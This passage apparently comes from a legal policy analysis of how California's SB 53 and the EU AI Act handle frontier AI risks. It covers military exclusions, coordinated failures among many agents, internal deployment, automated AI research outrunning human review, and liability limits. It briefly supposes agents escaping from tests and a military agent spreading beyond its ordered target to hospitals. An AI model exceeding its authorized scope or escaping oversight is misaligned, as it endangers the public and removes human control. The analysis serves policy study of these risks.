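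The exclusion matters more if a military agent gets out of control. If the army lawfully ordered an agent to attack an enemy's power grid and the agent spread to hospitals in Ohio, the developer could argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity. The state could reply that the army ordered only the attack on the grid, and that the spread to hospitals wasn't part of that activity. The text doesn't settle the question.

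In AGORA's copy, SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a defense contract forbade a developer to disclose incidents involving a classified model, the developer could argue that it need not report them to California. The word "strictly" should prevent a company from relying on a contract that only makes compliance inconvenient. But the company and the agency write the contract, so they could create a strict conflict themselves. California may have had little choice about some of this, since the US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate federal operations.

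The EU's exclusion is broader in that it also covers European governments and private contractors. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion on the EU treaty's provision on national security and on the special nature of defence policy, which is governed by public international law. The recital also places a civilian system outside the Act when it is used for military purposes (DATUREX's copy).

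The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act refers to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. An AI system is a model together with the software and tools that let people use it. A provider that sells the same model to banks and armies must therefore assess the model's systemic risks, even though the Act doesn't cover the army's targeting system. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model built only for an army. The wording on systems doesn't exclude it, but Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security, and the provider might never place the model on the market.

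An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog reports that the AI Act's national security exclusion took its present form late in the negotiations. It warns that national security and public security are hard to separate, though other laws may limit the exclusion's effect. When an interior ministry uses a model to identify protest organizers, the Act applies if this is ordinary policing but not if it is exclusively a national security operation. A government that is gradually taking more power would choose the label that suits it, and a court might not correct the label for years.

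### Causes outside one covered model

A catastrophe may also come from several models that each work as intended. Hacker and colleagues treat coordinated or parallel failures among many agents as one kind of systemic risk. Chin connects such failures to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small problems in a complex, tightly connected system combine into a disaster.

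In one hypothetical scenario, 300 companies let AI agents buy their electricity during a heat wave. The agents use models from five developers, and all have instructions to keep costs down. They wait for the price to fall, then switch on their companies' machines in the same minute. The grid fails, and 80 people die in the heat.

The blackout is a single incident with enough deaths to meet SB 53's threshold, but no agent attacked the grid, committed a listed crime or evaded control. Causation is also a problem. If any four of the five groups of agents would have been enough to cause the blackout, each developer could argue that its own model made no difference. A court might still find that all five contributed materially, but the harm would first have to come about in one of the ways SB 53 lists.

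The EU's definition refers to the capabilities of "models" in the plural, so it could cover a combined failure. But in practice, each provider assesses its own model and has no right to test its competitors'. A provider could simulate many copies of its own agent buying electricity together, which would reveal some of the danger, but it couldn't predict how the other four developers' agents would respond.

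**Smaller models.** A biology model below the compute trigger falls outside SB 53's definition because it isn't a frontier model, however good its advice on pathogens is. But the law's whistleblower rules cover catastrophic risks from foundation models of any size, so they may protect a frontier developer's employee who reports a smaller model. They don't protect employees of a laboratory that has never trained a frontier model, although its model may be just as dangerous.

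SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can cover harm that occurs after someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight frontier model. Deployment includes making a model available for modification, and a developer that publishes its weights can foresee that somebody will retrain the model. But the person who removes the safeguards usually has no duties under the law, because the retraining takes too little computing power to make them a frontier developer. The original developer has duties but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

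**Foreign developers.** SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't require the company to be in California, so a foreign laboratory could meet it. But the attorney general would need a court with jurisdiction over the laboratory and a way to collect a penalty. Under the text in INNOQ's *Article 2*, the EU rules apply to any provider, foreign or European, that places a general-purpose model on the Union market. They don't normally cover a foreign laboratory that offers its model only in its home country. A terrorist could use that model to make a pathogen that could spread to Europe and California.

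### AI research behind closed doors

Laboratories also use models they haven't released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Some comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026), a legal commentary, cites METR's finding that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

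The most worrying internal use is AI research. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

The danger is that agents may do research faster than people can check it. If agents produce a new model every week and reviewers need three weeks to examine each one, after twelve weeks the company will have built twelve models and examined only four. A hidden flaw could pass through eight unexamined models, each of which helped to build the next.

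SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a loss of oversight by itself. It covers automated research only if the research could foreseeably lead to mass harm through an escape or another listed pathway, though the risk counts even if no escape has occurred.

#### What California learns about internal use

SB 53's internal-use duty gives the state some information about these models. The framework's section on internal risks and the regular summaries to the state cover any internal use. The word "extensively" appears only in the requirement to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards. Kwon and Casper criticize the law for not defining the word, which could refer to the number of employees using a model, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. Because the ambiguity affects only that one requirement, it matters less than they suggest.

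Kwon and Casper's objection about timing is stronger. A company might assess a model in January and then retrain it every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, even though the company had dismissed each change as too small to matter. The next summary the state receives might describe this, but it wouldn't include the underlying test data. They also note that New York's registration system will identify developers without revealing which models they run internally.

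The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate would go further by requiring developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on deploying a model without taking part in the testing program would not cover a model that never leaves the company, because the bill defines deployment as giving somebody access outside the developer's custody. Officials could still ask to see such a model, but only if they knew it existed.

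#### Whether EU law applies before release

Whether the EU AI Act covers a company's internal use of AI depends on the Act's distinction between systems and models. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, including "for own use", and to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market. The duties on systemic risk apply to models, so on a literal reading, a company that uses a model only internally has no such duties. The Act's exemption for models used in research before they reach the market supports this reading.

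Pistillo considers two ways around it. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include supplying a model to the company's own staff for business use. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since they list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. Pistillo hesitates because this would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

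He finds the other argument more persuasive. Under recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A research agent needs tools, permissions and access to the company's code, so it is naturally part of a system. Kwon and Casper agree that most internal models in regular use would fall under the Act this way.

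The argument has two weaknesses. It relies on a recital, which can't override the Act's articles. The same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that its research agent isn't essential because engineers could do the work more slowly. The Commission could reply that the next model is the product and the agent built it. The Commission's position will get stronger as agents do more of the work.

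The EU AI Act may also not reach an agent that runs in San Francisco and helps only American engineers, because such an agent isn't obviously on the EU market. Pistillo notes that the Act can also apply when staff in the EU use an internal system or when someone uses its output there. Sending the agent's research results to an office in Dublin might be enough to bring it under the Act. But these provisions concern AI systems, so they don't by themselves trigger the duties on models with systemic risk. A company could also avoid them by keeping its automated research away from its European offices.

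Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper think the AI Office would mainly receive a general safety framework for an internal model, because the Code ties the more detailed model report to placing a model on the market. This conclusion fits poorly with their reading of recital 97. If integrating a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, a signatory should arguably have to submit the detailed report too.

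California's duty is therefore weak, but it clearly applies to a large developer's frontier model that never leaves the company. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks is stronger, but a laboratory can reasonably argue that the duty doesn't apply until the model is released.

### When penalties come too late

Fines and lawsuits can make companies more careful only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 trillion in damage this year. The expected damage is $20 billion:

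0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion

The company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion:

0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

If the company cares only about money, it won't spend more than $0.5 billion to remove the risk, although society would benefit from spending up to $20 billion. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Requiring insurance would help with moderate accidents, but no insurer could pay for a disaster of this size.

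The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award extra damages based on the larger risk. An agent that did $2 million of damage while breaking into a water company might cost its developer hundreds of millions. This could work well for agents that escape from tests, since small incidents have already occurred. It wouldn't help if the first serious incident was a pandemic. Courts would also have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about widely.

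In some scenarios, a lawsuit would also fail for reasons other than money. After a successful coup, the people responsible could control the prosecutors and the courts. After gradual disempowerment, a plaintiff would have to show which of thousands of companies caused the loss. Human extinction would leave no plaintiff. Only duties that apply before the harm occurs can help with these outcomes. SB 53's penalties for breaking a safety framework do apply beforehand, but they are tiny compared with the expected losses in this example.

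### Replies to these objections

Defenders of the laws can answer that no statute has to cover everything. Other laws already deal with some of these dangers, including the blackout caused by AI agents. Grid operators in North America must meet reliability standards and prepare for sudden changes in demand, whatever the cause. They can keep more power in reserve or limit how quickly large customers switch on their machines. These measures are probably a better remedy than a duty on five AI developers, although the developers could help by warning operators that their agents tend to act at the same time.

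According to Hacker and colleagues, recital 118 of the EU AI Act presumes that a very large online platform meets the Act's risk duties for a model built into its service if the platform complies with the Digital Services Act. The presumption ends if significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. They think the presumption can work only if the platform also assesses the risks that its model and its recommendation system create together.

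Another reply is that a statute needs elements somebody can prove. Gradual disempowerment is the best test of this reply, which is partly right, because a prosecutor couldn't say when the offense took place or who committed it. Even Stix and colleagues, who studied loss of control, left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

But a reporting duty needs much less proof than a penalty for causing harm. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, and governments could supply some of the data. For example, a benefits agency could publish how often its staff change a model's decisions. If staff changed 8 percent of decisions in 2027 and 0.1 percent in 2030, either the model had improved or the staff had stopped checking. The agency could find out which by planting a few errors in the files. Because this duty would fall on the agency that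 uses the model, the need for provable elements is a good reason to leave disempowerment out of a law on developers, but not to reject a reporting duty altogether.

In Europe, the list of systemic risks is open and could arguably cover slow harms, such as banks and ministries handing over their decisions to AI over ten years. A provider must consider risks to society as a whole, and this could be one. The Commission could then ask the provider to make its model require human approval for important decisions. If only one provider did so, banks that disliked the delay would switch to another, but the Commission supervises all providers on the Union market and could seek the same measure from each. A provider could object that the Code's drafters removed large-scale harm to human agency from an earlier list.

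Critics of catastrophe-focused laws object that these laws already cover too many speculative risks. Automated AI research is a useful test of this objection because part of it is already happening. Kwon and Casper write that Anthropic's chief executive reported that AI had written about 90 percent of the company's code. The idea that this will lead to an explosive increase in AI's abilities is still speculative. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues name full automation of AI research as a challenge that California still has to address, but they stress that the pace of progress is deeply uncertain.

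That uncertainty is a strong argument against banning automated research, but a weak one against requiring companies to disclose it, as Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would do. If automation is speeding up research only slightly, the disclosures would help the critics show it.
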